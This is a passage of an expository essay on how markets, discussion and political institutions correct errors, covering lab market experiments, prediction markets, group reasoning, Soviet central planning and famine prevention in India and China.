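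Edward Chamberlin had run a classroom market in the 1940s with much worse results. His students walked around and haggled in pairs. According to Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, prices were volatile and traders missed much of the available gain. Smith made every bid public and repeated the market several times. He thought both changes mattered, but because he made them together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

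### Traders that pick numbers at random

In 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested whether traders in a market with public bidding need to think much, by replacing people with programs that bid at random. Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market had 12 traders, and Gode and Sunder compared business students with two kinds of program under five patterns of supply and demand. One kind picked its price at random from the whole numbers 1 to 200. The other also picked at random, but could not choose a price at which it would lose money.

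Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total gains as a share of the maximum possible. Students and the programs that could not make a loss both came close to 99%. Programs without that limit reached about 90%. They concluded that high efficiency comes mainly from the rules of the auction, not from the traders' intelligence or desire for profit.

Gjerstad and Shachat reject this conclusion for two reasons. Gode and Sunder called the limit a budget constraint and treated it as one of the market's rules. An organiser has good reason to stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but no reason to stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her. He couldn't anyway, since only she knows what it is worth to her. Refusing to trade at a loss is something a sensible trader does for herself, so the programs had been given a small but important piece of rationality.

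Their other objection is that the programs' prices never settled. The standard deviation of prices within a period was typically 8.53 for the random programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a program that learned from earlier bids which prices others were likely to accept. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the 1993 results and found that they depend on a detail of the trading rules that nobody had noticed.

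Both objections seem right, but part of the original result survives. Getting goods to the people who value them most takes remarkably little intelligence, at least in a simple market where everyone knows what the good is worth to them. It takes more intelligence to produce a price that outsiders can learn from. Hayek's cannery owner needs such a price, because she uses a price set by strangers to decide how much tin to use. If that price jumped around at random all day, she would learn very little from it.

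### Half a clue each

In Smith's markets each trader knew her own value for certain. *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Plott and Sunder, 1983; final version 1988) studied a harder problem, in which no trader knew what an asset was worth but together they had enough information to work it out. Plott and Sunder ran 11 markets, each with 8 or 12 students, in the United States and India.

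In one design, a certificate pays 50, 240 or 490 francs (an invented currency), depending on a random draw. When the payout is 50, half the traders learn that it isn't 240 and the other half that it isn't 490. If the three payouts are equally likely, a trader who knows only "not 240" expects the average of 50 and 490, which is 270, and one who knows only "not 490" expects 145. If traders act only on their own clues, the price should be 270. But a trader whose clue was "not 50" would expect 365 and would willingly pay 300. When nobody offers 300, a clever trader can infer that nobody has that clue, so the payout must be 50.

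This was a hard task for students in a noisy room, but they managed it in some of the markets. In one where the certificate paid every trader the same amount, average prices in the last five periods were 240, 240, 50, 489 and 489 francs, against true values of 240, 240, 50, 490 and 490.

Traders failed to pool their information when the certificate paid them different amounts. In one such market, prices drifted upwards and then stayed at about the same level whatever the true outcome. Plott and Sunder suspected that traders could no longer tell whether an eager buyer had a favourable clue or would be paid more by the certificate. Splitting the certificate into three, each paying out for only one outcome, solved the problem. A trader who knows that outcome Y has not happened knows that the Y certificate is worthless to everyone, so she sells it, and the others can infer her clue from its price.

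These findings influenced much of the later work on prediction markets, although they rested on a handful of sessions. In *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019) repeated the five successful markets with 144 students and four times as much data, following a preregistered plan. They copied the original closely, including the hand-run auction and the sequence of outcomes. The replication largely failed. Prices were no closer to what traders would pay if they had pooled their clues than to what they would pay on their own clues alone. In a late period of one market, a certificate worth 230 francs to the traders who valued it most sold for an average of 215 francs in the original experiment and 98 in the replication.

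Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, then combined the two features that had seemed to help: a separate certificate for each outcome, and the same payout to whoever held it. With both in place, markets reliably pooled the clues. The result is encouraging for prediction markets, many of which have this form. It is less encouraging for Hayek's argument about ordinary prices, because buyers of tin differ in how much they gain from it and no separate security exists for each possible cause of a shortage.

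### Bubbles in an asset with a known value

Markets can also misprice an asset even when all traders have the information they need to value it. In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, Williams, Suchanek and Smith (1988) let people trade an asset that paid a random dividend at the end of each of 15 or 30 periods. Everyone received the same dividend and knew the odds, so traders could calculate the asset's value at any time by multiplying the average dividend by the number of dividends left. If the average dividend is 24 cents, for example, the asset is worth $3.60 with 15 dividends to come, $2.40 with ten to come, and 24 cents just before the last.

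Prices rose above the asset's true value and then crashed in 14 of 22 experiments. A trader who knows that the asset is worth $2.40 may still pay $3 if she expects somebody else to pay $3.50 in the next period, though she doesn't know how the other traders will behave. Experience helped. In a larger set of 26 experiments, Williams and colleagues found four in which prices seemed to settle near the true value early, and all four had traders who had traded in such experiments before.

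The pattern is robust enough that other economists have widely adopted the design. *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* draws on 33 published articles and 25 working papers. The cause of the pattern is less clear. Duffy and Unver produced similar bubbles and crashes with programs that behaved almost at random, so bubbles do not require clever speculation. But those programs anchored their prices on earlier ones and became less likely to buy as time passed, so some of the rise and fall was built in. Other experimenters saw no run-ups when traders could not borrow to buy and could bet on a fall by selling assets they did not yet own. This fits the theory that markets select against optimists only if somebody can bet against them.

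Bubbles disrupt error correction because they temporarily reward mistakes. A trader in Smith's classroom who misjudged the price made less money and changed her offer. But in a bubble, a trader who pays too much makes a profit as long as prices keep rising, so other traders learn to overpay too.

### Prediction markets against polls

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. These markets are attractive because people who know more have a reason to bet more. The fair test is to compare them with the cheaper method of asking people and combining their answers.

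Pavel Atanasov and colleagues ran that test in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). Over two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, more than 2,400 people made predictions about 261 events. The researchers randomly assigned them to a market or a poll, where they stated probabilities alone or in teams. They ranked people in the market by earnings and people in the poll by Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a forecast and what happened.

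Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and pushed the combined probability further towards 0 or 1 to correct for excessive caution. The polls' advantage was greatest at the start of questions that took a long time to resolve. A market does some of this weighting automatically, because successful traders have more to bet with. In a poll, a statistician has to do the weighting, and can test and improve the formula.

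*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), a later paper from the same research programme, compared markets and team polls again, with both ordinary and elite forecasters. The two methods were statistically tied. Small groups of forecasters with excellent records beat larger, less selective crowds under either method, so the choice of forecasters mattered more than whether they bet or answered polls.

Researchers have also bet on whether published findings would hold up when someone repeated the experiment. Michael Gordon and colleagues combined four such projects in *Predicting Replicability* (2021), covering 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences. The markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. Their prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the results, almost the same as the 0.56 for the average answer in a survey of the participants. Scientists evidently have useful doubts about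 each other's work that journals don't collect, but a survey can capture most of them.

Traders made some of the same errors. In one of the four projects, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics. Market prices implied that about 75% of them would succeed, and 61% did. With so few studies, the gap could be partly chance, but trading does not correct optimism that all the traders share.

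Critics often worry that somebody who wants a particular decision could manipulate the price by buying contracts. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006) paid some traders in a laboratory market to push prices up. The other traders expected this and adjusted, so the manipulators did not make prices less accurate. However, Corgnet and colleagues list this experiment among several in which prices were quite inaccurate to begin with. The other traders also knew that manipulators might be present, and a manipulator outside the laboratory could have far more money than everyone else.

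### A logic puzzle that groups can solve

Arguing groups do very well on problems whose correct answer is easy to defend. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave 143 American undergraduates a version of the selection task. In a typical version, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people pick A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

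Of the 32 students who worked alone, 9% solved the puzzle, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six. If 9% of people can solve it alone, only about 40% of groups that size would include one of them by chance, so copying whoever knew the answer can't explain the whole difference. Many of the groups without such a member must have worked out the answer in discussion, with one person doubting the 4 and another seeing why the 7 mattered.

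Once someone explains the 7, the others can check it for themselves. Hong and Page's model of diverse groups depends on this condition, and groups do much worse without it. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose the candidate whom the facts favoured. When the experimenters scattered his good points so that each member saw only a few, fewer than a quarter of groups chose him. Together the members still had all the facts they needed, but they spent their time discussing what they all already knew. In a 2012 review of 65 studies of this kind, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with scattered facts were eight times less likely to find the answer than groups whose members had all the facts.

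This is close to Plott and Sunder's problem, and talking solves it no more reliably than trading, though the two fail for different reasons. A trader has a motive to use her private clue but can't say what it is, and others may misread her bid. A committee member can state her private fact, but she has no particular incentive to do so and may not realise that the others haven't seen it.

### One loud voice

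Discussion can also spread an error. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) tested when this happens, with 1,360 people recruited online in groups of 40. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of calories in a meal, first alone and then in two revisions, and earned money for accuracy. In some groups, each person saw the average estimate of a few contacts, and everyone had the same number of contacts. In others, one person at the centre influenced far more people than anyone else. In a third set of groups, participants revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

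In the decentralised groups, the average estimate became more accurate even as opinions grew more alike, because people further from the truth tended to revise more. For example, suppose the true answer is 500 and three people guess 300, 480 and 900, an average of 560. If the person who guessed 480 is fairly confident and keeps her guess, while the others each move halfway to the average, the guesses become 430, 480 and 730. The average is then 547, which is closer to the truth.

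In the centralised groups, the average moved towards whatever the central person thought. This helped only if the truth lay in the same direction, and overall the group's error was more likely to grow. This is a good argument against letting one respected expert speak first. Talk could still do harm when nobody dominates, because the method relies on mistaken people being less sure of themselves, and in a political argument the most mistaken person may also be the most confident.

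### Real and appointed critics

An institution can try to prevent hasty agreement by appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the majority. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that groups with a member who sincerely disagreed came up with more original solutions than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues found that people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held, which may explain the difference. They could treat the criticism as a performance and feel that they had considered the other side.

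Both papers measured the ideas people produced, not whether their decisions were right. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) ran an experiment a little closer to practice, in which 201 employees and managers, in groups of three, chose which information to read before making a decision. Groups tended to look for material that supported the option they favoured. Including a member who really preferred a different option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

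The result qualifies Dewatripont and Tirole's case for paid advocates, because real listeners, unlike the judge in their model, care about motives when they weigh evidence. An appointed critic who finds a new document may still help a great deal, since the document is the same whoever found it, but one who offers only arguments is easier to dismiss. Organisations that want criticism therefore have a reason to keep people who actually disagree, even though this is less comfortable than rotating the critic's role among people who don't.

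### Who should ask the questions?

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues (2000) compared two ways of running a trial in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. Students played out disputes in which one party had a reason to hide a fact. The two parties questioned each other under the adversarial procedure, while the judge did the questioning under the inquisitorial one.

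The judge's questions brought more to light when one party knew the damaging fact and the other had no inkling of it, but the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent knew enough to guess where to look. This agrees with Milgrom and Roberts's model, in which a rival protects the buyer because he can produce the certificate himself. A rival who doesn't know that the certificate exists can't ask for it. Outside critics of a company may likewise not know what evidence exists, so their right to challenge it is more useful if somebody also has the power to inspect its records.

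### Starting again with the same money

Markets in these experiments corrected prices best when each trader knew her own interests and had several tries. They were unreliable at combining clues held by different traders, and they could magnify an error when traders hoped to resell. Discussion was best at correcting reasoning that someone could show was faulty. It did badly when the facts were scattered among the members, and it magnified the errors of anyone with too much influence. In an institution that uses both, arguments might help where prices are hard to interpret, as when a trader explains why she is selling. Few of these experiments tested such combinations, though the forecasting teams, who could discuss their reasons while competing for accuracy, came fairly close.

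The laboratory markets provide little evidence about selection. Smith's traders normally began each period with the same cards as before, and Plott and Sunder's with the same amount of money. A trader with foolish beliefs therefore had as much influence in the last period as in the first, and any improvement had to come from traders changing their minds.

Small stakes probably matter less for puzzles than for dissent. In Corgnet and colleagues' replication, students earned on average between $16 and $54 for sessions of two to three and a half hours, which may be enough to make people think about a puzzle. But nobody in any of these experiments risked a career by admitting a mistake, and nobody could be fired for dissenting or sued for disclosing a damaging fact. The official who signed the June boot order faces those pressures. Laboratory groups may so look better at correcting errors than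 the same people would be at work.

The experiments were also short, and the correct answer always became known. A trading period lasted minutes, and even the geopolitical questions were resolved within months. Participants could see how wrong they had been and try again under much the same conditions. A government that misjudges a new technology may wait ten years for a result, argue about what it means, and never face the same decision again. Even the markets on scientific findings could pay out only because somebody paid to repeat the experiments.

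## The historical record of planned economies

Soviet managers and officials worked under the pressures that laboratory experiments leave out. They could lose a bonus, a career or their life over a bad report, and it took decades to learn whether some of their decisions were right. The Soviet Union also offers the kind of comparison Hayek asked for, since from the early 1930s the state owned nearly all industry and allocated capital goods by instruction. After it collapsed in 1991, historians gained access to its internal letters, plans and complaints. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005) surveys what historians learned from them about the years up to Stalin's death in 1953.

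### How a plan worked

In principle, the state planning commission, Gosplan, matched supply to demand using material balances, which are tables showing where a good will come from and who will use it. Suppose steel mills expect to produce 10 million tonnes and factories request 12 million. The planners can raise the mills' target, cut the requests or import steel. If they raise the target, the mills need more coal, so the coal balance no longer adds up, and correcting it disturbs others. In the early 1930s, even Gosplan's most comprehensive balances covered only 30 raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery.

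In practice, officials mostly took last year's figures and increased them, a method Russians called planning "from the achieved level". Where they had no figures, they guessed. One supply official said that his office gave one branch 100 units and another 90, then swapped the amounts the next quarter to see what would happen.

Planning from the achieved level gave managers a reason to hide what their factories could do. Suppose a boot factory can make 120,000 pairs a year and its target is 100,000. The manager earns a bonus for meeting the target, and each year's target is set 5% above the previous year's output. If she makes 120,000 pairs, her next target is 126,000, which she can't reach. If she makes 102,000, she can meet her targets for three more years.

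Managers also asked for more materials than they needed. A heavy industry official once found that factories had fulfilled 102% of their production plans with 40% of the supplies they had requested. The previous year's figures were 103% and 40%. He could tell that the requests were inflated, but not which ones or by how much. A faster computer would not have helped him much, because the figures sent to him were already false.

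Ministries treated Gosplan in the same way. They proposed modest targets while quietly setting tougher ones for their own factories, and they withheld data from Gosplan on grounds of national security. The bargaining never really ended, because almost any superior could change a plan. Historians searching the ministries' archives have found only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939, and the rest are drafts. A factory usually received a few output targets halfway through the period, and officials worked out its cost targets afterwards for the reports. In 1946 the minister for the aviation industry complained that he would rather have one plan than see it change twenty times.

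Soviet planning was therefore centralized, but officials revised plans constantly. They usually did so because someone above them had intervened or someone below had lobbied, and much less often because they had learned that a plan was wasteful.

### How a shortage disappeared from the order books

When Soviet factories began producing motor vehicles in the early 1930s, vehicles were the country's scarcest capital good. The manufacturer demanded a whole year's output for its own use. Gosplan and a commission of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, each had different ideas about who should get them. After violent disagreement, the first allocation was more or less random.

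In 1932 the authorities filled 15% of orders for vehicles. The share rose to 50% by the end of 1934 and almost 90% by early 1937. Production grew in these years, but Valery Lazarev and Paul Gregory, who studied the records, concluded that growth alone could not explain the change. Customers had also learned that each allocation was based on the previous one, so they stopped asking for vehicles they did not expect to get.

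Suppose a mine needs 60 trucks and a mill needs 40, but the first allocation gives the mine 20 and the mill 80. In the first year each orders 200 as a precaution, and the planners can supply only a quarter of the trucks ordered. A few years later the mine orders 25 and the mill 85. The planners now supply 100 of the 110 trucks ordered and have good reason to think the problem is nearly solved, although the mine is still 40 trucks short and the mill still has 40 too many.

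Lange expected a planning board to find its mistakes by watching for shortages. Here the visible shortage shrank, but trucks could still be misallocated, because customers ordered according to what they hoped to get, not what a truck was worth to them. A price would have revealed the misallocation better, because the mine would have kept offering more for a truck than the mill could earn by keeping it.

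The mine's director could still appeal for vehicles from a reserve the leadership kept for special requests. Lazarev and Gregory examined the requests made in 1932 and 1933, separating economic arguments, such as a note from Gosplan that the plan depended on the vehicles, from political ones, such as the backing of a powerful patron. Only the political arguments helped predict which requests succeeded. Complaints reached people who could act on them, but those people were not mainly trying to correct the allocation.

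### Factories that could not fail

In a market, a mill that wasted its trucks for long enough might go bankrupt, and others would buy the trucks. The Hungarian economist János Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, described what happens when firms don't face this threat. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it has to cover its spending from its earnings, and a soft one if someone else, typically the state, will make up the difference through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy loans. The more likely the firm thinks a rescue is, the softer the constraint.

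Suppose a factory can spend 100 roubles on a project that has an even chance of returning 150 and otherwise returns nothing. On average the project loses 25 roubles. But if the state covers the loss from a failure with probability r, the factory's expected gain is 50 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.5 × (1 − r) = 50r − 25 roubles. Its managers will therefore want the project if they think a rescue is more likely than not.

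In *The Place of the Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in Economic Theory*, Kornai (1998) called his analysis a theory of exit, meaning the death of organisations. It explains how selection can stop working even when everyone can see the losses. By the mid-1920s, the Soviet trusts that ran groups of factories were moving money from profitable factories to loss-making ones. A manager who had judged her costs correctly lost resources to one who had not. Good accounts therefore helped the trust find money to transfer, but did not make the loss-making factory shrink.

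Economists disagree about why governments could not let factories fail. Kornai stressed the paternalism of officials towards the firms under them. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* puts more weight on the material balances. If the plan for tractors depends on a certain foundry, closing it disrupts the plan, however much money the foundry loses. Guriev (2017), in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, focuses on the incentives of the official in charge. His superiors reward him when the firm does well, so closing it would expose his own failure. If he gives it more money, it may recover, and he risks only public funds. These explanations are compatible, and Gregory and Harrison found some support in the archives for several of them. For example, the authorities kept funding research projects such as steam-powered bombers because they had already spent so much on them.

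The budget constraint was never completely soft. Managers had to lobby for subsidies, and the authorities sometimes cut funding or punished and replaced a manager, which was a form of selection. But the new manager took over the same factory, with the same products and the same reasons to hide its capacity.

Soft budgets exist in market economies too. Japanese banks kept lending to failing companies to avoid admitting losses, which kept more efficient rivals out. In a market, however, some lender usually goes bankrupt eventually, whereas the Soviet state owned both the lenders and the borrowers and had to absorb every loss. Guriev reports that the Soviet budget deficit rose from nothing to 30% of national output in the state's last years. He blames the failure to end soft budgets in defence, energy and agriculture. Falling oil prices and the campaign against alcohol, two popular explanations,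 each account for only one or two percentage points.

### Falling returns on investment

*The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after adjusting for how much each country invested in equipment and education. It also found that Soviet growth fell further behind that of other countries over time.

Easterly and Fischer argued that Soviet growth slowed because the country kept adding machines faster than workers, so each new machine added less to output than the one before. Japan and South Korea also relied heavily on accumulating capital, but their growth held up much better. Easterly and Fischer attributed the difference to Soviet industry's low elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily capital can replace labour.

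A standard formula shows how much this matters. Let output be

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

with K for capital, L for labour and a for capital's initial share of income. Suppose a is one third, the number of workers stays the same and the country doubles its capital three times. As σ approaches 1, each doubling raises output by 26%. If σ is 0.4, the first doubling raises it by 18%, the second by 7% and the third by less than 3%.

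The share of Soviet output going into investment more than doubled between 1950 and 1987, even as the returns fell. In a market, lower returns would have given investors a reason to look for other uses for their money. The cause of the decline is uncertain. Easterly and Fischer attribute it to a low elasticity of substitution, meaning that capital could not easily replace workers. *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* (Saul, 2017) also presents a rival explanation, that productivity growth itself fell because of rigid planning and soft budgets. The economist Brendan Beare later found mistakes in the data behind Easterly and Fischer's estimate of the elasticity, as the blog Nintil notes, which reopened the question. The two explanations may also overlap, since capital cannot easily replace workers in an economy that is slow to invent labour-saving machines.

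### Was the problem waste or slow change?

Peter Murrell (1991), in *Can Neoclassical Economics Underpin the Reform of Centrally Planned Economies?*, accepted that market economies had done better than planned ones. He asked whether this was because planned economies wasted resources in the ways textbook economics predicts, and was surprised to find little sign that they did.

One measure was technical efficiency, which compares a producer's output with that of the best producers using the same labour and equipment. Soviet cotton refineries averaged 93%, American power stations 90%, and ten French industries ranged from 71% to 94%. In a study of farming from 1960 to 1979, the Soviet republics scored 93%, and a matched group of American states, Canadian provinces and Finland scored 92%.

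Most of these studies compared producers only with the best in their own country. If every Soviet refinery had used the same wasteful method, all of them would have been rated fully efficient. Josef Brada and Arthur King avoided this problem by measuring Polish state and private farms against a single standard, and still found little difference. But later estimates that compared planned and market economies directly found a large gap, so Murrell's evidence on technical efficiency is weaker than it looked in 1991.

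His other main measure was allocative efficiency, or how much a country could gain by moving its existing workers and machines between industries.

| Economy | Standard of comparison | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet industry, early 1960s | Ideal allocation | 1.5% to 4% |
| Soviet industry, 1975 | Ideal allocation | 10% |
| Soviet Union | Efficiency of the United States | 2% of national output |
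| Hungary | Efficiency of West Germany | 20% of national output |

Murrell remarked that the 2% figure was "hardly an amount likely to encourage the overthrow of a whole socio-economic system". The evidence on trade was similar. All the planned economies except Poland exported what their resources suited them to produce, and did so more consistently than the average rich market economy.

These results count against the strict form of Mises's claim. If planners without prices for capital goods had been choosing blindly for thirty years, much of the country's capital would have ended up in the wrong industries, and moving it should have raised output by far more than 2%. The results do not rule out the narrower claim that planners calculated badly. The estimates compare whole industries, so they miss errors within an industry, such as a mill making the wrong kind of steel, and they ignore whether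 anyone wanted the products. Hungary's figure is also large. Soviet planners, moreover, worked in a world that had prices. They could watch what foreign firms built, and their own factories haggled with one another over prices, often illegally.

That leaves adapting to change as the more likely weakness. Nobody disputed that the planned economies were slow to adopt new technology, and Murrell noted that their shops offered little variety. A manager who introduced a new process risked missing this year's target while she installed it, and if it worked, her next target went up. But Murrell's direct evidence on innovation is thin. New steelmaking processes spread more slowly under planning, but the type of economic system was not a statistically significant explanation of the differences between countries. In industries where production methods had changed rapidly, the planned economies did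 better in foreign trade than market economies at a similar level of income. The case that planning failed mainly at discovery therefore rests partly on the fact that measured waste looks too small to explain the whole gap.

### What planning did well

Soviet output doubled between 1928 and 1937 while investment quadrupled, and until about 1970 output per head grew faster than in most countries. Few places that were poor in 1900 developed as much. The planners knew what they needed to build, because richer countries had dams, blast furnaces and railways they could copy. They lacked savings, but a government able to hold down consumption could force people to save.

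Soviet growth figures leave out much of the harm that planning did. To take more grain from the countryside, the state forced peasants into collective farms and told them how much land to sow. The sown area expanded as ordered, but planners could not control the harvest, and yields collapsed. The state kept taking its share, and between 5.5 and 6.5 million people died in the famine of 1932–33.

The Soviet economy also survived the German invasion of 1941 and afterwards produced nuclear weapons and rockets. Its leaders reserved their limited attention for military work, which had a clear goal and could be measured against foreign rivals. The army was an unusually powerful customer, because the defence minister sat on the Politburo and could complain there about suppliers. Aircraft designers competed for funds and for the respect of fellow specialists. The planned economy's greatest successes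 thus came in a sector with some competition and some room to challenge poor work. Even there, the authorities once reprimanded an aircraft factory's managers for poor work and rewarded them days later for fulfilling the plan, which measured only the rouble value of their output.

Governments of market economies direct labour and materials by order in major wars too, because orders can move resources faster than prices can when everyone agrees on a few urgent aims. Defeats at the front also reveal failures within months. Planners have neither advantage when they have to work out what millions of households will want next year.

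Large companies such as Walmart also plan internally, and many do it very well. But they use market prices and can lose customers if they plan badly. Their success therefore shows that central direction can work under competition, not that it can replace competition.

### Knowledge, incentives, dictatorship or isolation?

Missing knowledge and weak incentives are hard to separate in the Soviet case, because officials often lacked knowledge that managers had reasons to hide. Stalin tried to solve this by keeping the planning agency, Gosplan, small and not holding it responsible for results, so that it would have less reason to lie to him. But most of its information came from the producers, and it could check their reports only occasionally. Its independence also lasted only as long as Stalin trusted it. After rivals turned Stalin against its chairman, Nikolai Voznesensky, he had Voznesensky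 shot.

Missing knowledge was probably not the only problem with central planning, because letting factories make their own decisions worked badly in two cases. Sergo Ordzhonikidze, the minister for heavy industry, tried it at the end of 1932. He cancelled the central plans for supplying equipment to the iron, steel, coal and oil industries and told buyers and sellers to deal with each other directly. The buyers, who had soft budgets, placed hugely inflated orders. The sellers had no way to choose among them and faced criminal charges if they refused one. The following spring, the Politburo had the most radical reformers dismissed. Hungary decentralised more thoroughly in 1968, and its allocative efficiency then fell. Neither case is a clean test, but both suggest that letting factories decide does little good if they do not bear the losses from their mistakes.

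Privatisation alone may not make firms more productive. Russian firms privatised in the 1990s at first lagged behind state firms in productivity growth. Guriev points out that they pulled ahead in the early 2000s, when the government adopted stricter budgets. That fits Kornai's theory, although much else in Russia changed at the same time.

Dictatorship delayed some corrections. In the early 1930s, the Politburo held up plans for a canal between the White Sea and the Baltic until Stalin proposed using prisoners to cut its cost. The prisoners finished it on time and within budget, which raised hopes for forced labour, but the canal was too shallow to be of much use. By the late 1940s, the officials who ran the labour camps had concluded that the camps produced no surplus, and they proposed releasing all but the most dangerous inmates, but Stalin refused. Within three months of his death in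 1953, the security chief Lavrenty Beria released 1.5 million people, 60% of the inmates, under a plan drawn up five years earlier.

Gregory and Harrison (2004), in *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism*, argue that the Soviet economy did better after Stalin's successors reduced coercion. But the long decline that Easterly and Fischer measured happened under these milder successors, so terror cannot explain it. Gregory (2003), in *The Political Economy of Stalinism*, also blames the system more than Stalin himself. Authoritarian rule does not always prevent growth, either. Murrell recalled a Vietnamese official who defended one-party rule by pointing to Taiwan and Singapore, both of which had market economies.

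Isolation is a weaker explanation for economic lag in Eastern Europe than in the Soviet Union, because the smaller planned economies traded a good deal and still fell behind. China after 1978 comes closer to a useful test of the effect of competition. The Communist Party stayed in power but let private firms compete, and growth accelerated. But China also opened to foreign trade and technology, which makes it hard to separate the effect of competition from the effect of ending isolation. A cleaner test would keep the government and the trade rules the same, and allow new firms and bankruptcies in some industries but not in others.

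Historical comparisons of planned and market economies cannot separate the effects of planning from those of a lack of open criticism, because no country has run a fully planned economy in peacetime with free elections and a free press. Between 1930 and 1941, the Soviet government published almost 4,000 decrees and issued more than 28,000 secret ones, so many mistakes were hidden even from people who might have dared to challenge them.

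## Comparisons of open and closed political systems

Independent India is perhaps the closest example of a planned economy with open criticism. From 1951 its government drew up five-year plans, owned much of heavy industry and licensed private factories, while newspapers criticised ministers and voters could remove them. It is a rough test, because most farmland stayed in private hands and the economy was never planned in the Soviet sense. It can still be compared with China, which was also very poor in the 1950s but had neither a free press nor contested elections.

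### Famines and newspapers

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no independent democracy with a fairly free press had ever suffered a substantial famine. He thought famines were easy to prevent if a government tried, since it can hand out grain or pay people to work on roads. The people in charge don't go hungry when a harvest fails, so they need some other reason to try. Newspapers report which districts are short of food, and the opposition uses the reports against the government at the next election. Sen wrote that a government under this pressure "cannot help but make such an effort".

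Critics have disputed several cases. Drought struck the Indian state of Bihar in 1966, and the authorities declared a famine there the following year. Sen's defenders count Bihar as a disaster that relief largely averted. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, cites it as evidence against Sen and objects that his argument relies partly on assumptions about human motivation. The United States also shipped millions of tonnes of grain to India in those years, so Indian newspapers and voters were not solely responsible for the relief.

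*Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), a blog post, raised the case of Zimbabwe. Courts harassed journalists there and thugs threatened them, but the newspapers would still have reported a famine, and the post argued that Robert Mugabe could not stay in power if the people did not want him. Whether Zimbabwe was a democracy in Sen's sense is debatable. Malawi had multi-party elections, yet at least several hundred people starved there in 2002 after officials had sold the national grain reserve. We could defend Sen's claim by saying that Malawi's famine was not "substantial" or that Zimbabwe's press was not "relatively free", but if we did that every time, no evidence could ever count against the claim. It seems safer to treat it as a strong tendency.

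In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, Besley and Burgess (2002) compared how India's state governments reacted when food production fell or floods damaged crops. States with higher newspaper circulation and more electoral accountability responded with more public food distribution and more spending on disaster relief. This is better evidence than a comparison between countries, because the states shared a constitution and the study examined how each one reacted to bad news. However, states with many newspaper readers may differ in other ways, such as having better schools or more capable officials. The study also did not measure whether the additional food and spending saved lives.

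### Why China's famine was worst where the most grain grew

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's Great Famine of 1959–61, most of them in the countryside. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found that after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the rural population still had an average of about 2,300 calories per person per day. They estimated that about 800 were needed to prevent mass death and about 1,900 for heavy labour and healthy children, so the remaining food must have been very unevenly distributed. They also found that death rates were higher in provinces that produced more grain per person, which was not true in other years.

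Their explanation is the rule that determined how much grain the state took. At the beginning of each year, the central government set each region's quota by estimating the harvest and subtracting what the peasants needed for food and seed. Verifying a harvest often took more than a year, so officials worked from figures at least two years old. The region had to deliver its quota even if the harvest failed.

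Meng and colleagues illustrate the effect with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tonnes of food. The harvest is normal four years out of five and 20% lower in the fifth. The government wants all three places to eat equally well on average, so it fixes quotas that would leave each with about 134 tonnes in an average year.

| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
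| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota (delivered or received) | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a bad year, region A starves even though it grows more grain than region B. A 20% loss is 50 tonnes in A and only 34 in B, and the government does not adjust the quotas for either loss. The two regions still harvest 336 tonnes in total, so if the government adjusted the quotas after the harvest, all three places would get 112 tonnes each.

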